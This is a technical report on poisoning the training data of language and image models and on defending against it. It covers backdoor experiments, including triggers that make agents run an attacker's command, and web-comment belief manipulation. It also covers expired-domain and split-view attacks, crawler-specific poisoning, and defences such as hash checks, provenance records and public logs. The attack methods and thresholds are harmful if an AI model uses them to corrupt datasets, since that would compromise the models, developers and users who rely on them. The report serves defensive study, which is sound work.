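# Defending training data against poisoning by filtering, provenance checks and snapshot timing, and what patient attackers can still do

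## How poison enters a training corpus, and how little is needed

Data poisoning means planting or altering training material so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Language models learn from a corpus, a body of text that now contains hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and image models learn from collections of up to billions of pictures. Nobody reads or views these collections in full. Most of their contents come from the public web, where a stranger can post a comment, edit an encyclopedia article or buy a lapsed domain name, and the material they add may end up in a model's training data.

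Data poisoning is older than large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe forms ranging from flipping the labels on training examples, which lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, to making a hidden pattern in the input trigger one specific mistake. Most of the research assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could insert poisoned data and found cheap ways to do it for ten popular datasets. This made poisoning a practical concern for curators, those who assemble and publish datasets.

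### What attackers want

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a model a harmless backdoor that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. The model kept to English when they tried strings that looked much like the trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor this precise because the testers do not know the trigger.

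Belief manipulation, in which an attacker makes the model favour a claim or product in everyday use, needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed short passages praising Citroën cars over Renault ones into training data, and ran the same test with two other pairs of companies. They then measured how often the model gave a sentence favouring the planted brand a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did so 52.5% of the time, close to chance. With the passages at 0.001% of training tokens, the figure rose to 63.7%. Later training on clean conversations removed most of that shift. In runs with more poison, passages without question-and-answer labels moved the model about as far as labelled ones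 before that later training, so a filter may have little to detect beyond the opinion itself.

Some attackers simply want to make the model useless. Mixing meaningless text into a corpus is the plainest way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse. They found

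Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where the constant C and the exponent a both change with the model's size and with how long it has trained. They also proved that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε, the exponent would ordinarily be 2, and halving the poison would quarter the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which is the puzzle their theory sets out to explain. For a curator the practical point is that this kind of damage depends on the share of the corpus. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, and the harm shows up in ordinary quality scores.

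In a hybrid attack, which researchers call a denial-of-service backdoor, the model writes gibberish only after a trigger phrase. The best evidence on how little poison an attacker needs comes from studies of this attack.

### Three kinds of source

An index dataset is a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user must download the content separately. LAION-5B lists five billion image addresses with their captions. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and Carlini and colleagues say curators don't distribute copies because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The curator controls the list and the captions, but the owner of each web domain controls the image. A user may download an image years after the curator saw it, and two users of the same dataset can end up with different data. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address serves after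 the curator has seen it and before a user downloads it.

A snapshot is a fixed copy of a changing source, such as Wikipedia, taken at a given time. Anyone can edit the live encyclopedia, and volunteers undo bad edits, often within minutes. Each article's text becomes final in the snapshot when the copying process reaches it, and later edits by attackers or volunteers don't change that copy. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a malicious edit just before a predictable snapshot, so that it is copied before volunteers undo it.

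An open crawl is a collection of pages from across the web that no curator vouches for. The best known is Common Crawl, which publishes its collections at regular intervals. Millions of site owners, and everyone they allow to post, control the content, and each page is fixed in the collection on the day the crawler fetches it. Carlini and colleagues group Common Crawl with Wikipedia because both publish finished copies, but they add that Common Crawl has no trusted original for comparison and no trusted curator who could spot a malicious change. This difference matters more for defence than the similarity does, because Wikipedia's operators could hold a snapshot back until their moderators have caught up, while the web as a whole has no such moderators.

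Open crawls also supply most of the text. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in the large public corpus Dolma 3 and for all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. The defences with the strongest guarantees, which check downloads against the curator's original or delay a snapshot, therefore cover image collections and a small fraction of text, while most of a text corpus depends on weaker checks.

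### From web page to training run

Planted text has to pass through several stages before a model learns from it. The table lists the stages, who is in charge of each, and the defences available to them. Not every corpus goes through every stage. For example, the download check matters mainly for index datasets.

| Stage | Who is in charge | Defences at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text or images go online | Site owners and moderators | Logins for commenters, limits on posting rates, removal of spam |
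| A curator or crawler collects them | Curator or crawl operator | Choice of trusted sources, provenance records, random or delayed snapshots |
| A user downloads the dataset | The user | Comparison of each file with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes |
| Software extracts the text from each page | Corpus builder | Separate treatment of comments and other visitors' text |
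| Cleaning removes junk and duplicates | Corpus builder | Ordinary quality filters, filters built to find poison, comparison of successive crawls of one page |
| The model trains | Model developer | Methods that reduce the influence of suspect items |
| The developer tests and releases the model | Model developer | Searches for backdoors, removal of poison found late, checks on the model's actions |

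Li and colleagues sort defences more coarsely, into those that act before, during and after training. Nearly everything within a curator's reach comes before.

Some planted material never reaches the training corpus. Graf and colleagues considered using advertisements, because advertisers can place text on pages they do not own, but this failed. Common Crawl stores each page as the server first sends it, without running the page's scripts, so the space for the advertisement is still empty. Comments are usually in the page the server sends, so the crawler collects them.

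To put a number on the whole journey, Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training corpus. They multiply three terms:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The researchers multiplied the chance that a page accepts outside text by the chance that this text survives crawling and extraction, and by the chance that the page then survives cleaning. To estimate these, they scanned 181,857 stored pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced real comments with test passages in their own copies without posting anything on live sites, and ran the result through the public software behind Dolma 3. The product was 0.13%.

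An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages (this report's calculation). Only 3.4% of the scanned pages had comments, so an attacker who skips the rest makes about one-thirtieth as many attempts. But many sites have protections against automated posting that don't show in a stored page, so more attempts may be needed. Other developers' cleaning may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

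### The 250-document result

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, who published it in October 2025. Earlier experiments had expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus, typically 0.1%. Developers commonly train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so bigger models have bigger corpora. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attacker would need more poison for a bigger model, which would give it some protection.

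Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models trained on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. To install the denial-of-service backdoor, each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Text was already visibly broken at a gap of 50.

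The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the gap passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, which trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The extra clean text neither diluted nor delayed the effect. The attack's success rose after a model had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, whether its corpus was small or large.

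Two further experiments in the same paper test more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the data. In the first, the researchers trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model processed, whatever their share. The second experiment used fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished model into an assistant. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 other fine-tuning runs in which the number again decided success, although no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

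The belief-manipulation experiment also fits the pattern, though Graf and colleagues did not design it to test this. They kept the poison at 0.001% of tokens as they increased model size. The shift towards the planted brand rose from 3.0 percentage points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. The larger model's corpus was twenty times the size, so it contained twenty times as much poison. Larger models may also learn more from each example, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of the larger dose.

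### Why a count matters more than a percentage

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the largest corpus in the Souly experiments, which held 260 billion tokens, they would need about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used (again this reference's own calculation). In the experiment, 250 were enough. If that number stays the same as corpora grow, every new source a developer adds gives the attacker another place to plant the same small number of documents.

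Percentages also mislead defenders, because a corpus with a contamination rate of 0.00016% sounds clean. That rate is also far too low for spot checks to detect. If every document in that 260-billion-token corpus were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Nobody has a settled explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may offset the dilution. They also found that poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same training batch, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, spreading the poison thinly does not put an attacker at a disadvantage.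 They expect real attacks to spread it too thinly for packing to reduce its effect.

In its plain-language account of the study, Anthropic qualifies the importance of the document count. It argues that attackers could always produce enough documents but had difficulty getting any of them into a dataset, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. This is a fair point about index datasets and snapshots, where an attacker may be certain of placing a page. It carries less weight for open crawls, where any attempt may fail and the number of successes required determines the size of the campaign.

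### Where the count may not hold

Souly and colleagues tested simple, low-stakes backdoors that made models produce gibberish or switch language. They chose these behaviours partly because they are easy to measure straight after pretraining, the main phase of training. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. It notes that earlier work found some harmful behaviours harder to plant, including backdoors in code and the bypassing of safety guardrails. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that every commercial model receives.

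*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a harder test, an attempt to plant a backdoor in an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data and put each model through three rounds of clean training before testing it. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the malicious command.

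With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never fired in models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it fired on at most 1.4% of prompts. The attack became strong only when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, which is roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model, judging by the document counts in the smaller runs. At that proportion, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

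So the number 250 does not carry over to this behaviour. It is less clear whether some larger constant would. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, in order of increasing model size. These results don't fit the idea that success depends on a fixed number of poisoned documents, or on a fixed share of the corpus. But each figure comes from a single run, and results vary between runs. Three runs of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Souly and colleagues also measured their from-scratch models during and at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after the clean training that followed. The zero at 250 documents could therefore mean that the models never learned the behaviour, or that the later training suppressed it.

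No model in these experiments has more than 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect the danger at full scale to be at least as great, but they are extrapolating from their main runs on three small models, where attack success rose with model size at a fixed share of poison.

Defenders can sensibly use 250 documents as a planning figure. It comes from the well-tested attack that needs the fewest documents, whose true threshold is between 100 and 250. A defence that stops this attack will also stop attacks of the same kind that need more. The figure is not evidence that anyone can take over a commercial model's actions with 250 web pages.

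### What a filter has to achieve

Recall is the share of poisoned items that a filter catches. If N poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, then N × (1 − r) of them get through, and an attacker who needs 250 survivors must send

N = 250 / (1 − r)

An attacker must therefore plant 25,000 documents to defeat a filter with 99% recall, and 250,000 if recall is 99.9%. We calculated these numbers from the Souly figure of 250 documents, and they show why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Raising recall from 50% to 90% only increases the requirement from 500 documents to 2,500, but each additional "nine" after that multiplies it by ten.

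Whether 25,000 documents is an obstacle depends on how long the attacker has. An attacker who posted them all in one week would have to post more than 3,500 a day, and a site's moderators or a crawl operator might notice. Over five years, the attacker would need to post only about 14 a day across the entire web.

The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss each poisoned document, independently of the others. In practice, documents from one attacker tend to resemble one another, so a filter that detects the pattern may remove nearly all of them, and one that doesn't may remove almost none. A recall of 99% on last year's known poison is weak evidence that the filter will catch poison in a form its designers never saw.

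Raising a filter's recall also tends to raise its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly removes. In the corpus of 155 million documents imagined above, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer may well accept that loss, but no one could check the filter's work by reading what it removed, since more than 99% of those documents would be clean.

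Anthropic's researchers nevertheless call poisoning somewhat favourable to the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then study the dataset and the finished model. This argument is strongest when the defender keeps methods private and can revise them after the data arrives. It is weaker for open corpora, whose builders publish their cleaning software. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs that software on drafts before posting them.

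## Checking that a download matches what the curator saw

Someone who downloads an index dataset can compare each file with the one the curator collected and discard any that differ. This stops split-view poisoning, because a swapped file no longer matches, and unlike a filter, it doesn't require anyone to guess what poison will look like. The check takes little computing, but it also discards a great many harmless images, and the most popular download tool leaves it off by default.

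### Buying an address

People lease domain names and must keep renewing them. When a holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what every address on it serves. An index dataset published years earlier still lists those addresses, and every later download collects whatever the domain then serves, so the new holder doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset. Criminals already buy lapsed names, including those of defunct banks, to exploit the trust people still place in them.

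An attacker could also hack a site, put pressure on its owner or alter unencrypted traffic. Carlini and colleagues measured only how much of a dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They took ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned web images, and used two data centres to look up every domain in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, which are slow and expensive to buy.

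Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which came out in 2022. It was 1.04% for Conceptual Captions 3M, from 2018, and 6.48% for PubFig, a small set of faces from 2010. COYO-700M was an exception, with 1.51% in the year of its release. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second (this report's calculation).

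A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date and found that an attacker could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed by then. A curator who wants to record what each file looked like therefore has to do so at collection, because some domains may have new owners by publication.

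### Who would receive the poison

Buying an old dataset's domains helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to them for twelve months from August 2022. Their server returned "not found" for every image request, so they did not poison anyone's data.

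About 15 million requests arrived each month, from search crawlers and other visitors as well as dataset users. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half its requests there were for that dataset. By this rule, Conceptual Captions 3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. The paper reports more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The rule misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses, so the true number is probably higher. Many downloaders also requested the images in the random order of the dataset's index, which other visitors would have little reason to do.

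### Whether swapped images change a model

Earlier researchers who poisoned CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text, assumed that the attacker could write the captions as well as change the pictures. Someone who buys a domain can change only the pictures, so Carlini and colleagues tested that weaker attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using images whose domains were for sale.

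In one half of the test, the researchers tried to make the model mistake a chosen picture for something else, such as an apple. They took 1,000 captions containing the word "apple" and replaced their images with the chosen picture. They did this for ten words, each with its own picture. In the other half, they targeted the CLIP-based filter that blocks explicit images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. For each of ten harmless pictures, they took 1,000 captions that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe and replaced their images with that picture, so that the filter would learn to block it. The domains would have cost less than $1,000 for each half.

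They then trained one model on all the changes at once. It mislabelled six of the ten pictures in the first half, and the filter blocked nine of the ten in the second. These rates are rough because they come from a single training run and few pictures, but they show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions. Attacking each picture required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset. An attacker with $60 could control more images than the whole test used, but would have less choice of captions, and the attack depends on finding suitable ones.

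### The search for real attacks

People could have bought these domains for years before anyone published the method. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, and examined every domain that hosted more than ten of its images. When they compared images by appearance, one domain showed both signs. A squatter had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison turned up two more domains, but both were false alarms because their owners had let their registration records lapse and had re-encoded their pictures.

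LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original files, so the researchers had only the numerical summaries CLIP had made of each image at release. By August 2022, about nine months later, 183 million images across 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains no longer closely matched their summaries. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

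This is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on these two datasets by 2022. The sampling could have missed a small attack, and a hacked site would not show a change of owner. The search also ended before the paper made the method widely known.

### How the check works

The defence uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function that turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 bits.

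1. When the curator collects a file x, they compute its fingerprint h = H(x) and store it in the index beside the address and caption.
2. When a user later downloads a file x′ from that address, the download tool computes H(x′) from the raw file, before resizing or re-encoding it.
3. If H(x′) = h, the tool keeps the item. Otherwise it discards both the image and the caption.

To get past this check, an attacker would need a poisoned image with the same SHA-256 fingerprint as the original, and nobody knows a practical way to make one. The fingerprints for LAION-5B's 5.8 billion entries would fill about 186 gigabytes (this report's calculation), a tiny fraction of the space the images need.

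Each item needs its own hash, because a mismatch in the hash of a whole archive shows only that something in it has changed. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a poisoner who flips one label in a training set of 100,000 rows. For tables, it proposes hashing each column separately and combining the hashes, so that a mismatch shows which part changed.

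The method also works outside web images. *HackerSignal* (2026), a text collection for research on cyber threats, omits the text from some sources but includes a hash and length for each item, so anyone who obtains the text elsewhere can check that it matches. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) provides hashes for its medical images, so people who get the images from the original hospitals or archives can confirm that the files are identical.

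### What the check costs

A cryptographic hash changes completely when a website re-encodes, crops or resizes a picture, or replaces it with a sharper copy. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the files from a 2018 download. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who kept only the matching images would discard 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available, nearly all of them probably harmless.

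Dead links shrink these datasets before any check begins. DataComp is a family of index datasets released in April 2023, whose largest pool has 12.8 billion images. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that its researchers could download less than 90% of the DataComp images they wanted. By April 2026, a crawl described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had tried 372 million DataComp addresses and obtained a file from 76.1% of them. Only 39.6% of the addresses gave a usable image, mainly because the team rejected small pictures. People who have already lost that much data have a strong reason not to discard more.

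A curator can avoid the problem by hosting the files. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) did this for about 12 million images because strangers can change what open-web links serve, and the links would otherwise need regular monitoring. Hosting was possible because the images were understood to be in the public domain. Copyright rules it out for most web images.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks that changes little or not at all when the file is resized or re-encoded. A user who compared perceptual hashes could keep most of the re-encoded pictures that SHA-256 rejects. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for every image.

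Attackers can exploit the same tolerance that makes these hashes useful. Researchers have shown that an attacker can alter an image, often in ways people barely notice, until its perceptual hash matches that of a different image. An attacker could do this to a poisoned picture before uploading it, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

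That judgement is right about determined attackers, but perceptual hashes do catch cruder substitutions. In the search for real attacks, comparing images by appearance caught the squatter's advertisements without raising the two false alarms. The attacker in the CLIP test needed only an undisguised copy of the chosen picture, and a perceptual check would at least make such an attack require more skill. Curators can use the check to clean up a dataset, but they should not rely on it for security.

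### An old defence that few people switch on

The reviewers of the Carlini paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and that the paper revealed no fundamental flaw in any established defence. The researchers accepted this description but replied that large datasets had gone without this protection for a decade. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an intruder types database commands into a web form. SQL injection remains dangerous because many programmers don't use preventive measures that have been known for years.

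When Carlini and colleagues began their work, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two face datasets with about 60,000 and 100,000 images, came with cryptographic hashes. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the images against the hashes. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also wrote a verification option for img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. The option is still off by default. Version 1.47.0, current in October 2026, computes and saves a SHA-256 hash for every file, but compares it with the curator's hash only if the user specifies which column of the index contains the curator's hashes. The documentation suggests the check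 for people who "want to be extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

DataComp users can easily miss the option to check images against their hashes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that DataComp's curators supply a hash with each image address, and puts downloads of the datasets at 2.2 million. The download instructions in mlfoundations' *DataComp* (2023) give a command that runs img2dataset but do not mention verification, so a user would have to read the download script to learn whether it checks anything.

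The table shows what a user could expect from an ordinary download. The entries for the older datasets and the three without hashes date from the Carlini survey, and the maintainers of those datasets may have made changes since.

| Dataset or tool | Fingerprints available | Checking in an ordinary download |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Cryptographic, added after the 2023 disclosure | Only if the user turns it on |
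| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M | Cryptographic, added after the 2023 disclosure | Only if the user turns it on |
| DataComp | An image hash | Instructions do not mention it |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual only | No exact check possible |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None | None possible |
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic | On by default in one of six popular scripts |
| PubFig | Cryptographic | One of six popular scripts, as a separate step |
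| img2dataset | Computes SHA-256 for each file | Off by default |

The standard installer for Python packages, pip, by default requires a hash for every package if the user supplies one for any of them, according to its *Secure installs*. A similar rule for datasets would turn on verification whenever the index contained hashes. General download programs are no further along than img2dataset. Users of curl, one of the most common, were still discussing hash checks as a possible feature in June 2026, in a thread that includes Brooks (2026), *Curl feature idea, download hash checking*. One proposal on the curl mailing list was to put the hash in the web address, so that anyone who copies the address also copies the hash. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent already work in a similar way. *ScatSpotter* (2024) describes how the checksum is used both to find a dataset and to validate it, though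 someone must still host a copy.

A user who turns verification on also has to choose the right type of hash, because a tool cannot compare one type with another. Carlini and colleagues describe the hashes for the LAION datasets as SHA-256, but LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes them, describes those for LAION-5B as MD5, an older type. The example in img2dataset's documentation also uses MD5. The choice affects security too, and pip rejects MD5 because it would give "a false sense of security". People can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, but they have no practical way to match the hash of a file someone else made. MD5 therefore still stops a stranger who buys an expired domain, but it may not stop a site owner who prepared a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash before the curator arrived.

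### Rechecks, new owners and servers that recognise crawlers

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells data users to discard every file that fails a hash check. It also asks curators to download their own datasets again periodically and remove or flag whatever has changed. This is manageable even for the biggest collections, since img2dataset's developers report downloading 5.8 billion LAION-5B images in seven days on ten machines. But a recheck protects only people who then use the corrected list, and an attacker can act between rechecks.

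Public registration records usually show when a domain last changed hands, so curators could also drop altered images only from domains that appear to have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues used these dates to search for real attacks. They did not test them as a defence, but their results suggest that this rule would keep most of the harmless images that strict hashing discards. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a strict hash check would discard 1.8 million live images, but among domains with more than ten images, only three had both altered files and an apparent new owner. The rule would catch someone who buys expired names, but not someone who hacks a site or an owner who turns malicious.

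Both of these checks assume that a site sends everyone the same file, which Carlini and colleagues list among the things dataset users take on trust. A server can often distinguish dataset downloads from ordinary visits. In the researchers' logs, 77% of requests carried the same user agent, the label a program sends to identify itself. This label was hard-coded in img2dataset and named a version of Firefox from February 2020, which few real visitors would still have been using. A malicious server could send poison to requests with that label and the original picture to everyone else, including a curator who opens the page in an ordinary browser. To reduce this risk, a curator should run rechecks with the same tool and settings as the dataset's users, from a network address the site is unlikely to recognise.

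This trick does not defeat a hash check at download, because the tool checks the file the user received. The trick can still work when the curator first builds the index. If the server gives the crawler a poisoned file and human visitors a harmless one, the curator will store the hash of the poisoned file.

### What a match proves

If a downloaded file matches the curator's hash, it is identical to the file the curator hashed, but an attacker may have poisoned that file before the curator hashed it.

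When the curator computes the hash also matters. LAION assembled LAION-5B in summer 2022 and computed its hashes in early 2023, in response to the Carlini study. Unless LAION hashed copies it had saved earlier, anyone who took over a domain in between could have had their own file recorded as the original.

Files in LAION-5B could also match their stored hashes and still be harmful. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared its stored hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links as a result. If a user had downloaded one of those images unchanged, its hash would have matched. The stored hashes made the clean-up safer because LAION could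 find the entries without opening any images.

A person and a program can also read different text from the same file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDF documents in which the text on the page differs from the text that software extracts. Many PDF readers and language-model services were vulnerable. If a curator approves such a document after reading it on a screen and stores its hash, every later copy will match the hash, but the model will train on words the curator never saw.

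The check also relies on nobody having tampered with the index. Anyone who can edit the index can replace both an address and its hash so that the attacker's file passes the check. Digital signatures and public logs are meant to prevent this, but users must still decide whose signature to trust.

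## Recording where data came from and deciding whom to trust

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the curator fingerprinted, but the user must still decide whether to trust the curator and whoever supplied the file. Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who handled it and what they changed. With a good record, a curator can trace tampering to the step where it happened and remove everything that came from a malicious source. The record can't show whether a web page was already poisoned when the crawler fetched it. This matters most for open crawls, where curators must decide how far to trust millions of sites they know nothing about.

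### What to record

The table lists what a record should hold for each item and why.

| Entry | What the curator can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Web address | Find every item from a domain that turns out to be malicious |
| Time of collection | Check whether the domain had already changed hands |
| Cryptographic hash of the raw file | Detect any later change to the file |
| Handler (the person, company or program that collected the item) | Isolate everything that passed through a hijacked account or faulty tool |
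| Each later change, with its author and a hash of the result | Find the step at which good data became bad |

The time of collection comes from the curator's own clock. Dates printed on the page are less reliable, because the site's owner can write anything there.

In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partner agencies recommend that curators sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. Someone who permanently crops or resizes an image should store the result as a new entry that documents the change. To make a digital signature, the signer combines the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the secret key was used to sign that version of the file, but it identifies the signer only if the key's owner has kept it secret.

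Someone with a key could still rewrite old entries and sign them again. To prevent this, the agencies recommend an append-only store, where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. Such stores usually rely on a Merkle tree. A program hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes those hashes together in pairs until only one remains. This final hash, called the root, changes if any item changes.

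*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies this to a training set of sound recordings. The entry for each recording is

ℓ = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of recording ‖ hash of its features)

where ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end, and the features are the numbers a program has extracted from the sound. Because the label is part of the entry, flipping a single label changes the root. Each program in the pipeline signs its output before the next one uses it, and the training program refuses to load any data if the root doesn't match.

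*Atlas* (2025) extends the record to training, including the settings and the changing model weights. It places the root of one pipeline's tree inside the next tree, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data.

An append-only store complicates deletion, and curators sometimes have to delete data, as LAION did when it removed links to abuse images. The NSA and its partners accept that older material may need to be deleted. A curator can delete the file and keep its entry in the store, since the entry holds only the file's fingerprint and history.

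### Content credentials

Some provenance records are stored in the file itself. Content credentials, for example, are signed metadata that a camera, editing program or publisher attaches to an image or other media file to show who made it, what tools they used and how it was later edited. A curator could use them to confirm that a photograph came from the news agency named in its caption.

Credentials do little to show whether an unknown publisher can be trusted. An attacker can attach valid credentials to their own picture, and the NSA guidance concedes that the metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether content is "true". A curator who accepted only files with credentials would also reject every legitimate file that lacks them. Credentials are most useful for preventing impersonation when a curator already has a list of trusted publishers.

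### Public logs

The hash check in the previous section relies on the curator giving everyone the same correct index. Carlini and colleagues state this as an assumption of their defences. A dishonest curator, or an intruder on the curator's server, could send one company a special index with poisoned captions and matching hashes. The company's checks would all succeed, and other users would have no reason to notice the attack.

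Carlini and colleagues propose a public log modelled on certificate transparency, a system that protects web browsing. A browser trusts a website because some authority has issued it a certificate, and a careless or hacked authority might issue one to an impostor. Certificate transparency puts every certificate into public append-only logs, where the real owner of a site can spot a certificate they never requested. *Right to History* (2026) describes the two kinds of proof that make such a log useful:

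- An inclusion proof is a short chain of hashes which shows that an item is in the tree, without the need to download the rest. For an index as large as LAION-5B's, with 5.8 billion entries, the chain would contain 33 hashes and take up about one kilobyte (this report's calculation).
- A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. If people compare the versions they have received, the operator can't keep one history for some of them and another for the rest.

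For a dataset, the curator would enter the root of each release in the log. A user would compute the root of the copy they received and look for it there. If a curator sent one customer a poisoned version, that customer's check would fail unless the curator had also logged the poisoned version's root, and then anyone could see two roots for one release. Carlini and colleagues suggest logging download programs too, since a doctored downloader could skip the hash check. They also expect a log to help people find wrong captions and expired addresses over time.

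This works only if users look. As the previous section described, many don't even turn on a hash check already in their download tool.

### When every signature is valid

The following example is invented, but each step uses a measure described above.

1. In 2024, a stranger posts a comment on a motoring blog that praises one make of car over another. The blog doesn't require an account, and its owner leaves the comment up.
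2. In 2026, a crawler fetches the page, records the address, time and hash, and signs the entry.
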